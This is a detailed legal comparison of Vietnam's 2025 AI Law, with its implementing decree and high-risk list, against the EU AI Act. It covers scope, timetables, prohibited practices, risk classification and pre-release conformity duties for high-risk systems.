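# Vietnam's AI Law and the EU AI Act Compared

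## The two laws, their timetables and whom they cover

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the "AI Act") and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15, the "AI Law") both regulate artificial intelligence across the economy and put the heaviest duties on the systems that could do the most harm. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since February 2025. The AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026. Its risk-based structure and many of its terms come from the AI Act, but it is far shorter and leaves most of the detail to the executive.

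The AI Act is, in form, a product-safety regulation. European law has long required the makers of toys, lifts and medical devices to show that a product meets safety requirements before they sell it. The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI. The provider checks its system against a list of requirements, affixes the CE marking and then answers to market surveillance authorities. As an EU regulation, the Act binds companies in every member state directly, without national laws to transpose it. It has 113 numbered articles and 14 annexes, and its text has changed since 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and added a ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records its publication on 24 July, and the regulation came into force on 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments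 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change in the full text.

The AI Law has 35 articles, ten of which cover promotion through state computing infrastructure, a development fund, training and help for start-ups. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie call it a framework law, one that needs further instruments before companies can apply it. The Government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), supports this description, since 18 of the 35 articles contain a clause leaving details to the Government.

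Those instruments have a fixed order of rank. The National Assembly passes laws, the Government issues decrees that detail them, and the Prime Minister issues decisions, which often contain lists or plans. Each instrument must comply with those above it. In the document numbers, QH15 marks a law of the 15th National Assembly, ND-CP a Government decree and QD-TTg a Prime Minister's decision. The main decree on AI is No. 142/2026/ND-CP ("Decree 142"), which the Government issued on 30 April 2026 and which took effect the next day. The Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems, No. 33/2026/QD-TTg ("Decision 33"), followed on 30 June and took effect on 15 August. A separate decision, No. 367, sets deadlines and names the agencies responsible for carrying out the law, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*.

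Anyone who reads only the 2025 text will therefore misjudge what the law requires. Article 9 defines a high-risk system in one broad sentence about "significant harm". Decree 142 then tied high-risk status to the Prime Minister's list, as MLex reported in *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) counts 46 systems on that list. The decree also exempts foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, from risk classification, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. The law itself contains no such exemption. Commentary from autumn 2025 is even less reliable, because much of it describes drafts that the Assembly later changed.

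### From one chapter to a separate law

Vietnam's first statutory rules on AI were a chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which the National Assembly passed in June 2025. The chapter included a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and, as VietNamNet reported, a labelling rule for AI-generated products from 1 January 2026. The Government decided to replace the chapter, and in late August it told the Ministry of Science and Technology to draft a separate law. By late September the ministry had published a draft, with comments open until 20 October. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie wrote at the time that the ministry had "rushed the draft out".

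The draft changed during the consultation. Version 2.0 of the draft for Vietnam's National Assembly, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), dated 6 October, covered AI activities in Vietnam. Four days later, a new draft also covered activities elsewhere that affect users or organisations in Vietnam. The final law dropped that extension. It also dropped the draft's fourth, "unacceptable" risk level and its revenue-based fines, as MLex noted in *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). The Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025 with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Article 33 of the AI Law repealed the earlier chapter, which had been in force for two months.

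The drafters said little in public about which foreign laws they had used. The state news agency's account of the vote, which VnExpress carried, describes an approach that draws on "global experience" but names no country or bloc. The approach is to control the inputs through data management, the use of AI through legal and ethical frameworks, and the outcomes through accountability. When the law took effect, the minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, stressed a different principle, which VietnamPlus calls "human-in-command." Under this principle, AI is a support tool, and people keep ultimate responsibility in critical social matters.

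The drafts are better evidence of borrowing. The 10 October draft defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one able to do many kinds of task), or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name or trademark, whether paid or free. This is the AI Act's definition almost clause for clause, with an added exception for non-commercial open-source releases. The draft also has close counterparts to the AI Act's "systemic risk" and "substantial modification". Le and Do, in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, call the enacted law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become a template abroad. That description fits the drafts better than the final text, because the Assembly cut much of the borrowed material, including the general-purpose models in the provider definition.

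### Systems, roles and borders

Both laws regulate "AI systems" and define them in nearly the same words, as machine-based systems with some degree of autonomy that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The wording closely follows a definition that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, revised in 2023, so the similarity alone does not show that Vietnam copied the EU. In *Need-to-know aspects ahead of AI law*, Dang and Thai (2026) read the wording as a reference to "global concepts".

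One difference between the definitions could matter. The EU AI Act says an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", whereas the Vietnamese definition, as translated by the Government's translators and two law firms, requires the ability to adapt after deployment. Read literally, the Vietnamese definition would exclude any model that its maker freezes at release, as a great many commercial products are. The Government is very unlikely to intend this, since the list in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers automated lending and exam-marking systems without requiring that they keep learning.

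The laws differ more in the roles they define. Under both, the provider is the party that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer is the party that uses it in professional or commercial work. Dang and Thai define "provider" more broadly, as anyone who supplies or distributes a system, but the statute's test is whose name or brand the system carries. The AI Act also covers importers, distributors and product manufacturers, which reflects its origins in product law. The AI Law has none of these roles but adds a "developer", defined as whoever designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a system and directly controls the technical method, the training data or the model's parameters.

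A bank that commissions a loan-scoring tool from a software house and runs it under its own name is provider and deployer under both laws. Under the AI Act, the software house is not an operator unless it also markets the tool itself, though it may have to cooperate with the bank to some extent as a supplier. Under the AI Law, it is a developer and has few duties before release, because the main high-risk obligations in Article 14 fall on providers and deployers. After a serious incident, however, the developer must help repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, and the bank may seek reimbursement from it for compensation paid to victims.

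Vietnam's law also imposes duties on the "user", meaning anyone who interacts with a system or relies on its output. Users must record and report serious incidents, and users of high-risk systems must follow the operating instructions. The EU AI Act exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI in a purely personal capacity.

Foreign companies can come under the AI Act without selling anything in Europe. It covers any provider that places systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever the provider is based, and providers and deployers abroad if someone uses their system's output in the Union. The AI Law covers foreign organisations and individuals "participating in artificial intelligence activities in Viet Nam". Dang and Thai think that a system built entirely abroad is still likely to fall under the law once its owner provides it for use in Vietnam. Their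 reading seems right, because Article 1 counts provision as an AI activity.

It is harder to tell whether the AI Law applies when only a system's output reaches Vietnam. Suppose a company in Singapore runs a scoring model on its own servers and uses the scores to turn down applicants in Hanoi. If the applicants were in Lyon and the company used the scores there, the AI Act would apply. For the applicants in Hanoi, whether the AI Law applies depends on whether this counts as activity "in Viet Nam". The October draft would have settled the point with its clause on effects in Vietnam.

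Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs outside certification before use, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. According to Digital Policy Alert, the ministry's draft decree of February 2026 contained detailed rules on local operations, but the Government left them out of the final text. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) concludes that the position of cross-border services remains uncertain. Under the AI Act's simpler rule, every non-EU provider of high-risk systems must appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

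Both laws exempt defence. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it covers police systems, which have a section in Annex III, its list of sensitive uses. The AI Law excludes activities "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes". It does not define "security", and without the word "national" directly before it, the term could cover some police work. Decree 142 also exempts systems serving the internal operations of Party, political, defence and security agencies from being listed on the public AI portal, according to Viet An Law.

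Vietnam's AI Law covers research more broadly than the EU AI Act. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, most testing before release, and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Vietnam's October draft had similar exemptions for research, but the enacted law lists research and development among the activities it governs. The difference is smaller in practice than it appears, because most Vietnamese duties begin only when a provider is about to put a system into use, although the ban on training with unlawfully obtained data applies earlier.

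### When the duties start

The EU began first and will finish last.

| Date | Vietnam | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | | Definitions and first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 1 March 2026 | AI Law takes effect | |
| 1 May 2026 | Decree 142 takes effect | |
| 2 August 2026 | | Commission can fine model providers; most remaining rules apply |
| 15 August 2026 | Decision 33 takes effect | |
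| 2 December 2026 | | Added ban applies |
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline for existing systems in most fields | |
| 1 September 2027 | Deadline for existing systems in healthcare, education and finance | |
| 2 December 2027 | | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Until July 2026, the EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. According to its recitals, it did so because technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements) were late, and because compliance had become more burdensome than the legislators expected.

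Vietnam, by contrast, dropped a staged start for new systems before enacting its law. The draft that Baker McKenzie described in autumn 2025 would have started the high-risk duties on 1 July 2027 and given systems already in use until mid-2029. For high-risk systems, though, the enacted law's start was partly nominal, because the list of them did not exist until the summer of 2026. Decision 33 therefore gave listed systems already running on 15 August 2026 until the two 2027 deadlines. Listed systems launched in the following six months have until 1 March 2027, whatever their field. As a result, a hospital system that went live on 14 August 2026 has until September 2027, but one that went live two days later has only until 1 March.

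Vietnam's high-risk duties fall due nine months before the EU's in most fields, and three months before in healthcare, education and finance. But the portal and guidance needed for compliance may not be ready in time. Decree 142 required operators of systems that predate the law to file a notice and a transition plan on the AI portal by the end of June 2026. On 5 June, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal had not opened and that the authorities had announced no formal alternative. The firm also reported that guidance on conformity assessment was missing. A similar lack of guidance led the EU to delay its own high-risk duties.

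The laws differ more sharply on systems already on the market. Article 35 of the AI Law requires all of them to comply by the 2027 deadlines. They may keep running until then unless the authority finds a risk of serious harm and orders a halt. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the high-risk duties, so an Annex III system launched as late as November 2027 can still qualify for the exemption. The EU's bans apply to both old and new systems, but Article 35 does not make clear whether Vietnam's prohibitions bind existing systems during the grace period.

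In Vietnam, a bank that has used the same high-risk program to approve loans since 2025 would have to make it comply with the AI Law before 1 September 2027. In the EU, the bank could keep using it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless someone significantly redesigned it.

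## Which AI systems are banned and which count as high-risk

A company covered by either law first needs to know whether it may run its system at all. Article 5 of the AI Act bans "AI practices", most of which involve a particular technique or setting, while Article 7 of the AI Law bans "acts", and most of its clauses depend on the purpose for which someone builds or uses a system.

### What each law bans

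Both laws ban manipulation that harms people. The AI Act covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intends to distort behaviour. Vietnam's clause, in the translation by VGP, covers "deceptive or synthetic elements simulating real persons or events". It applies only if someone uses them "intentionally and systematically" to deceive or manipulate, and serious harm follows. A gang that clones a relative's voice to trick a family out of its savings breaches both laws. A betting app that detects when a gambler is most vulnerable and sends an offer at that moment could breach the EU ban. Vietnam's manipulation clause is unlikely to cover the app, because it simulates nobody.

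Both laws also ban the exploitation of vulnerable people. The AI Act and Vietnam's October 2025 drafts list the same three sources of vulnerability: age, disability and social or economic situation. Vietnam's enacted law has a longer list that includes children, the elderly, people with disabilities, ethnic minorities, people without full legal capacity and people with "cognitive or behavioral difficulties". Poverty is no longer included, although the list is open-ended. Here too, Vietnam bans only exploitation carried out "in order to cause harm", whereas under the AI Act a harmful effect is enough.

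The remaining EU bans have no named counterpart in Vietnam:

- Social scoring, which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.
- Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.
- Building or expanding face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV.
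- Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation.
- Real-time face recognition and other remote biometric identification by police in public places, outside a few purposes such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack.
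- "Nudification", the making of intimate images of real people without their consent, together with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus added this ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

Some of these practices may still be illegal in Vietnam under other rules. Article 7 bans using data in breach of personal data, intellectual property or cybersecurity law, so a company that scrapes images of faces without a legal basis could violate it. A nudification app could fall under the clause against AI that infringes people's "legitimate rights and interests". Social scoring and emotion recognition are harder to bring under these provisions, unless another Vietnamese law already forbids what the operator is doing.

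Two of Vietnam's bans go further than anything in Article 5 of the AI Act. The first covers creating or spreading fake content that could seriously damage national security, public order or the safety of society, even if it has not yet done any harm. The AI Act mostly handles deepfakes by requiring labels and leaves unlawful content to other legislation. The second bans building, supplying or using AI to commit any act that is already illegal, which critics say is broad enough to leave room for official discretion. Someone who commits fraud with a chatbot would therefore also breach the AI Law. This ban matters more for developers, because building a tool for an unlawful purpose is a breach even before anyone uses it. Under the AI Act, such a case would fall to criminal or consumer law, which Article 5 leaves intact.

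Article 7 also forbids disabling or falsifying human oversight, removing mandatory labels and hiding information that the law requires companies to disclose. In the EU, these acts would usually breach the duties for high-risk systems or the transparency duties, but they would not be prohibited practices.

### How the fourth tier became a list of acts

Vietnam's drafters began with a list much closer to the EU's. Version 2.0 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), the draft of 6 October, had a top tier of "unacceptable" risk. It banned social scoring by both state agencies and companies, and building large face databases from images gathered without a specific target. It also banned dangerous fake content and AI meant to oppose the Vietnamese state, neither of which is on the EU list. The draft would have let the Prime Minister add systems to the list,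 and it exempted research done in a controlled setting away from the public.

Four days later, the National Assembly's draft 5.0 kept the six named bans but dropped the Prime Minister's power to extend them. It also prohibited unacceptable-risk systems "in any form", while the earlier version covered commercial uses and those with large-scale effects.

The list was shorter by 17 November, when the science minister presented the bill to the Assembly's Standing Committee. The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* describes four kinds of unacceptable system: those that support illegal activities, deceive people with simulated persons or events, exploit vulnerable groups, or spread dangerous fake content. Social scoring, face databases and opposition to the state are not among them. It is unclear why the drafters removed these.

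The Assembly's science committee proposed additional bans on using AI to incite political unrest, manipulate votes, commit fraud or insult people's honour, according to Anh Huy in *Proposal to add regulations prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate elections*. It also wanted the bans to apply to users and to cover violations as early as the research stage. The final law does not mention elections or defamation, but Article 7 opens with a general clause against misusing AI systems, which may be a response to the committee's concern about users.

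When the Assembly dropped the fourth tier, it put prohibited behaviour in separate provisions, MLex reported. Under the October drafts, providers would have had to check whether their products belonged to a class of systems that could not be sold at all. Article 7 instead prohibits conduct. An image generator can be a lawful product in the medium tier even if one of its users breaks the law by forging a news report about a massacre. That user can be a private individual, whom the EU AI Act's exemption for purely personal use would normally shield from a deployer's duties.

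The change also brought the Vietnamese text closer to the AI Act in form. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids selling, putting into service or using AI for the listed practices. It does not require anyone to classify a system as an "unacceptable risk", although people often describe the EU's scheme as a pyramid with that category at the top.

Extending the bans also requires legislation in both places. The EU had to pass an amending regulation to add nudification. In Vietnam, the Prime Minister cannot add to Article 7, but any new offence in another law automatically widens the clause on unlawful acts.

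### The risk tiers

Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act has two main sets of duties for AI systems. The heavier set applies to high-risk systems. The other requires disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes and certain other systems, and a system can be subject to both sets. Almost all other systems have no specific obligations, while general-purpose models have separate rules.

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a product-safety law in Annex I that requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III. A provider can avoid the Annex III classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption never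 applies to a system that profiles individuals.

Vietnam assigns each system a single risk level. A medium-risk system is one that could confuse or manipulate users because they do not realise that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. This level corresponds roughly to the systems covered by the EU's disclosure rules. Systems that are neither high-risk nor medium-risk are low-risk. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, systems for internal use, office-support tools, technical editing software, some back-end processing and AI in games or films may fall outside the high and medium levels under Decree 142.

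High risk is the difficult category because the AI Law and Decree 142 use different tests. Article 9 of the law uses a broad test of "significant harm", and the risk level also depends on the system's impact, its sector and the number of people it affects. On its own, Article 9 could cover thousands of products. The decree uses a list instead. Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* explains that, under Article 6 of the decree, an unlisted system can be only medium or low risk.

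Law firms disagree on whether only listed systems are high-risk. VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) equates high risk with the list. Viet An Law mentions the list but also describes a system as high-risk if it meets one or more of the general criteria. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* likewise explains the category through factors such as the potential for significant harm. The narrower reading fits the text better. Article 6 of the decree sorts every system into one of three groups, and none of them covers unlisted high-risk systems, so the criteria make most sense as guidance for whoever compiles the list. Some doubt remains, because a decree ranks below a law and an official could cite the law's broadly worded Article 9 after a serious accident. An unsure provider can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance.

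In Vietnam, the Prime Minister can change the list by issuing a new decision. In the EU, the Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission must consider every year whether Annex III and the bans need revision. The European Commission's *Komission kertomus Euroopan parlamentille ja neuvostolle* (2026), the Finnish text of this year's report, reached the Council on 20 May.

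### The 46 listed systems and Annex III

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) describes many of the AI Law's concepts as taken from the EU AI Act. That was a fair description of the statute in January, but the list of high-risk systems later issued in Decision 33 draws little from the Act's Annex III.

| Field | On Vietnam's list | Treatment under the AI Act |
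|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 systems, 25 of them in aviation | Annex III covers safety components in road traffic; sector law governs most vehicles and aviation |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 systems, mostly for deciding benefits and registrations | No separate field; Annex III covers public benefits and sensitive biometric categorisation |
| Education | 3 systems: self-study content from uncontrolled sources, exams and ranking, monitoring of learners | Annex III covers admissions, grading, placement and exam monitoring |
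| Healthcare | 2 systems, both for surgical or treatment robots | Annex I covers medical devices that need outside assessment; Annex III covers emergency triage |
| Banking | 2 systems: high-value transactions and automatic loans | Annex III covers credit scoring of individuals |
| Court proceedings | 1 system: large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases | Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law |
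| Hiring and managing workers | None | Annex III |
| Policing | None | Annex III |
| Migration, asylum and borders | None | Annex III |

More than half of Vietnam's list concerns aviation, with separate entries for aircraft refuelling, boarding gates, debris on runways and applications for airport security passes. This level of detail suggests that ministries wrote the entries for their own fields. One entry names public services under the Ministry of Construction, and the aviation entries use many industry abbreviations.

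The AI Act leaves AI in vehicles and other transport products mostly to other EU laws. Section B of Annex I lists legislation on motor vehicles, railways, marine equipment and civil aviation. Under Article 2(2), almost none of the AI Act, including its high-risk requirements, applies directly to AI in products under those laws. Instead, the Commission must take those high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the sector legislation. The Digital Omnibus also works through sector legislation. It amends the civil aviation regulation, No. 2018/1139, alongside the AI Act, as the bill's title in the Council of the EU's *Az Európai Parlament első olvasatának eredménye* shows. A self-driving car is a high-risk system subject to direct duties under Vietnam's AI Law, while in the EU its maker mainly follows vehicle law. The two AI laws overlap more on traffic signals and water supply,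 because Annex III of the AI Act includes safety components in both.

Vietnam's high-risk list includes few healthcare systems. It omits, for example, programs that read chest scans for signs of cancer. In the EU, such a program would normally count as high-risk because it would be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Vietnam's health ministry may still set its own conditions for the program, since Article 6 of the AI Law lets ministries regulate AI in their sectors.

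Vietnam's list includes some policing uses under transport. One entry covers systems that detect violations or identify people in real time at transport hubs and major public infrastructure, where authorities act on the result without an officer independently checking it. In the EU, police use of live face recognition in this way would be illegal outside the few exceptions in Article 5. Other entries cover airport systems that flag suspicious behaviour or refuse to let a passenger board. The list does not cover crime prediction, the evaluation of evidence or asylum claims.

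The most important difference may be the role of human review. In Vietnam's high-risk list, as published by LuatVietnam, more than 30 of the 46 entries apply only if the system acts without some form of human approval, confirmation or supervision. For example, an air traffic system is high-risk if it issues orders to aircraft, but not if it gives the controller advice. Under Annex III of the EU Act, classification depends mainly on what the system is for, and human approval of the result does not normally change it.

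Vietnam's approach makes sense where the danger comes from a machine acting too fast for anyone to stop it. It is weaker for decisions about people, because an official who handles hundreds of files a day may approve whatever the software recommends. It also lets companies easily avoid the high-risk tier by adding a reviewer. The conditions often require "independent" approval, so a reviewer who merely clicks a button may not be enough, but Decision 33 does not define "independent".

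### Four systems under both laws

In Vietnam, a bank's software for scoring applicants and approving loans is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the amount reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam. A phone app that automatically grants small loans could fall below that threshold, even if it rejects thousands of people a day. In the EU, software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk whatever the size of the loan and whether or not a credit officer approves it. The EU's narrow exemption for harmless systems doesn't apply, because credit scoring is a form of profiling. Vietnam's entry may be wider in one respect, because it refers to "borrowers", which could include companies, whereas Annex III covers only natural persons.

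Decision 33 does not list CV-screening tools, so they are not high-risk in Vietnam. Such a tool would be medium-risk if it talked to candidates who might mistake it for a human recruiter. If it only ranks files for the personnel department, it is probably low-risk. Article 7 could still apply if the ranking amounted to discrimination that other Vietnamese law forbids. In the EU, Annex III covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Ranking people by their predicted performance is profiling, so the provider could not use the exemption. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify.

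The two laws differ most sharply on classroom cameras that read pupils' emotions. Vietnam lists them as high-risk, so a school may use them once the provider has met the requirements. The entry covers monitoring with biometric data, including gaze tracking and emotional data. It also covers frequent automatic feedback on attention, expressions or results, if the feedback causes distress or invades privacy. The entry has no condition about human review, so a system stays on the list even if a teacher checks every alert. In the EU, a school may not use the cameras if they infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety. Software that only tracks a student's eyes to detect cheating in an exam is not banned, because it infers no emotion, but it is high-risk under Annex III.

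Decision 33 also lists systems that infer or classify ethnicity, belief or religion, where authorities use the results as a basis for administrative management, inspection or enforcement. Vietnam therefore permits such systems, subject to certification by an outside body. It would be easy to assume that the AI Act bans them all, but its ban on biometric categorisation applies only under these conditions:

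- The system works from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking.
- It sorts people individually. A system that only estimates the make-up of a district is outside the ban.
- It does so to deduce or infer one of the characteristics in Article 5. Religious belief and race are on that list. Ethnicity is not there by name, so the ban covers an ethnic classification only if it counts as an inference about race.
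- No exception applies. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or the categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement.

An office would meet these conditions if it used camera images to mark individual residents as members of a religion and then chose whom to inspect. Ordinary administrative inspection is not "law enforcement" under the AI Act, where the term covers criminal offences and threats to public security. If the same office inferred religion from surnames, addresses and donations, the ban on biometric categorisation would not apply, because these are not biometric data. The system might still breach the ban on social scoring if the classification led to unjustified treatment, and it would be high-risk if the office used it to decide who receives public benefits. In every case, EU data protection law restricts the processing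 of information about religion.

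## What must be done before release, and the rules for general-purpose models

A provider whose system is lawful but high-risk must complete several steps before release. A bank's automatic loan-approval program, for example, requires most of them. In this example, the bank is both provider and deployer, and the loans are large enough for the program to be high-risk in Vietnam as well as in the EU. From mid-February 2027, any such new program must meet Vietnam's requirements before it goes live in Hanoi.

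### Classification and the dossier

Under both laws the provider classifies its own system. In Vietnam no official approves the result, but the provider is legally responsible for its accuracy. The Ministry of Science and Technology offers an electronic tool to help, and VietQ's *Thiết lập cổng dữ liệu quốc gia, phát triển hệ sinh thái* (2026) notes that companies do not have to use it. Banks may soon have to follow a second scheme, because in August 2026 the State Bank proposed its own three risk levels for AI systems in banking, according to Dân trí's *Ứng dụng AI trong ngân hàng sẽ được phân theo 3 mức* (2026).

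The bank then writes a classification dossier, which Vietnam requires for medium-risk and high-risk systems. It describes the program's purpose, the setting for its use, the people it affects, the main input data and the measures against risk. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 allows documentation that follows an equivalent international standard. It also allows an impact assessment already prepared under personal data law to replace the dossier or form part of it.

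The EU file must contain much more. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the provider to document the system's design choices, architecture, training data origins, test results and oversight measures, and the provider must keep the file for ten years. A bank that has prepared the EU file should have most of what Vietnam requires, but a bank that starts with the Vietnamese dossier would still have most of the EU work to do.

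Vietnam's law also protects trade secrets in unusually direct terms. Under Article 14, providers do not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameter sets when accounting for their systems. But Article 28 requires companies under inspection to hand over training data and other necessary information, and Article 31 requires officials to keep any source code they receive secret, so the drafters evidently expected them to receive some. The AI Act is more explicit. Authorities may demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess conformity and testing and audits have proved insufficient.

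### Who checks a high-risk system

Article 13 of the AI Law provides two routes for conformity assessment. Systems on a special part of the Prime Minister's list need a certificate from a registered or recognised outside body. For all other high-risk systems, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body. LuatVietnam's text of Decision 33 has a column for each route, and only six of the 46 systems have their mark in the column for outside certification:

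- programs that make the final decision on which people and areas qualify for ethnic-policy benefits
- programs that stop or claw back benefits on suspicion of fraud
- programs that distribute budget money or support under an algorithm
- programs that classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative measures
- robots that treat patients on a doctor's order without a health worker confirming each adjustment
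- large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases

The other 40 systems can go through self-assessment, including the loan program and all 31 transport systems. A company that makes driverless vehicles or software that keeps aircraft apart may therefore assess its own product under the AI Law, although transport law may impose a separate check. The two healthcare entries may overlap. A fully autonomous surgical robot is listed under self-assessment, but it may also fit the description of the treatment robot that needs a certificate, so a cautious maker would get one.

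Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of most of the sensitive systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring, hiring, education, public benefits and policing, assess conformity themselves. Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III, but their providers can also avoid an outside assessment if they fully apply official European standards. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, where product law already required it. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* argues that Vietnam speeds up deployment by "bypassing" the third-party assessments that the EU requires for many high-risk systems. This is true of some products but wrong for most Annex III uses.

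The bank would therefore assess its own loan program under both laws. For a program that makes the final decision on ethnic-policy benefits, Vietnam is stricter, because the EU would let the provider do the assessment. MediaLaws' point holds better for the cancer-scan programs that Vietnam's high-risk list omits and the EU normally sends to an outside assessor. Viet An Law notes that the Vietnamese authorities may require an independent assessment of a high-risk system, so self-assessment is not always enough.

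Providers also need an organisation that can carry out an outside assessment. In May 2026 VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations in Vietnam were licensed to assess AI systems, and advised providers of high-risk systems to be careful about launching them. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the six systems that need a certificate than for the bank. Two months earlier, Đào, Nguyễn and colleagues (2026), in *Cơ chế đánh giá sự phù hợp đối với hệ thống AI*, were still studying the EU's procedure for lessons that Vietnam could use. In the EU, many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities, including the authorities that appoint assessment bodies.

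Technical standards are appearing slowly. VietQ's *EN 18286* (2026) reports that the first important one for the EU, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. The standard covers the quality-management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of high-risk providers. A provider that follows a European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement, but only after the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Accuracy, data and the other requirements need their own standards.

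Vietnam has adopted an international standard as TCVN ISO/IEC 42001:2025, which VietQ's *Chuẩn hóa hệ thống quản lý AI* (2026) describes as a framework for organisations to manage AI. The standard applies to the organisation rather than to individual AI systems, so a bank could follow it and still have a loan program that fails the requirements of Article 14.

### What the assessment covers

In Vietnam, the assessor checks the system against Article 14 of the AI Law. Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* sets out Article 15 of Decree 142, which adds detail. The EU requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

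| Subject | Vietnam | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and control risks; review after significant changes | Continuous process over the system's life, covering foreseeable misuse |
| Data | Good quality, suitable and representative, within technical capacity | Also an examination for bias and gaps |
| Records | Dossier and logs, as far as assessment and inspection need them | Annex IV file; automatic logs, which providers keep for at least six months |
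| Information for deployers | Purpose, safe operating conditions, known risks | Detailed instructions, including accuracy levels and limits |
| Human oversight | People can monitor the system and intervene | People can understand, override and stop it, and know the danger of over-reliance |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Only a general duty of safety, security and reliability | A separate requirement, with accuracy figures in the instructions |

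The two laws look alike in summaries because their headings are much the same. Vietnam's law requires less under those headings, and some requirements were dropped during drafting. The National Assembly's draft of 10 October 2025 would have required providers to reduce bias in their data and to ensure accuracy and cybersecurity suited to the system's stated purpose. Article 14 of the enacted law contains neither requirement. Decree 142 restored part of the data rule by requiring representative data.

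The loan program could pass the test for human oversight even though it is high-risk in Vietnam precisely when no credit officer approves its decisions. Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene, so the bank could comply by giving staff the power to stop the program and reverse a refusal.

Both laws also require the bank, as deployer, to use the program for its stated purpose, watch for faults and make sure people can intervene. The EU Act adds three duties towards borrowers. Before first using the program, the bank must assess how it could affect fundamental rights, a duty that applies to private companies when they score the creditworthiness of individuals. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in deciding about them. If it turns an applicant down, it must, if asked, clearly explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision.

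Vietnam's October draft had a similar right to an explanation, covering the input data, the method of processing and the grounds for the result. The enacted law replaced it with a duty to publish a functional description, an account of how the system works and warnings about its risks. A rejected applicant in Hanoi could learn how the program works in general without learning why it refused the loan. Vietnam requires impact assessments only from public agencies. For borrowers, this gap seems more serious than any difference in who carries out the conformity assessment.

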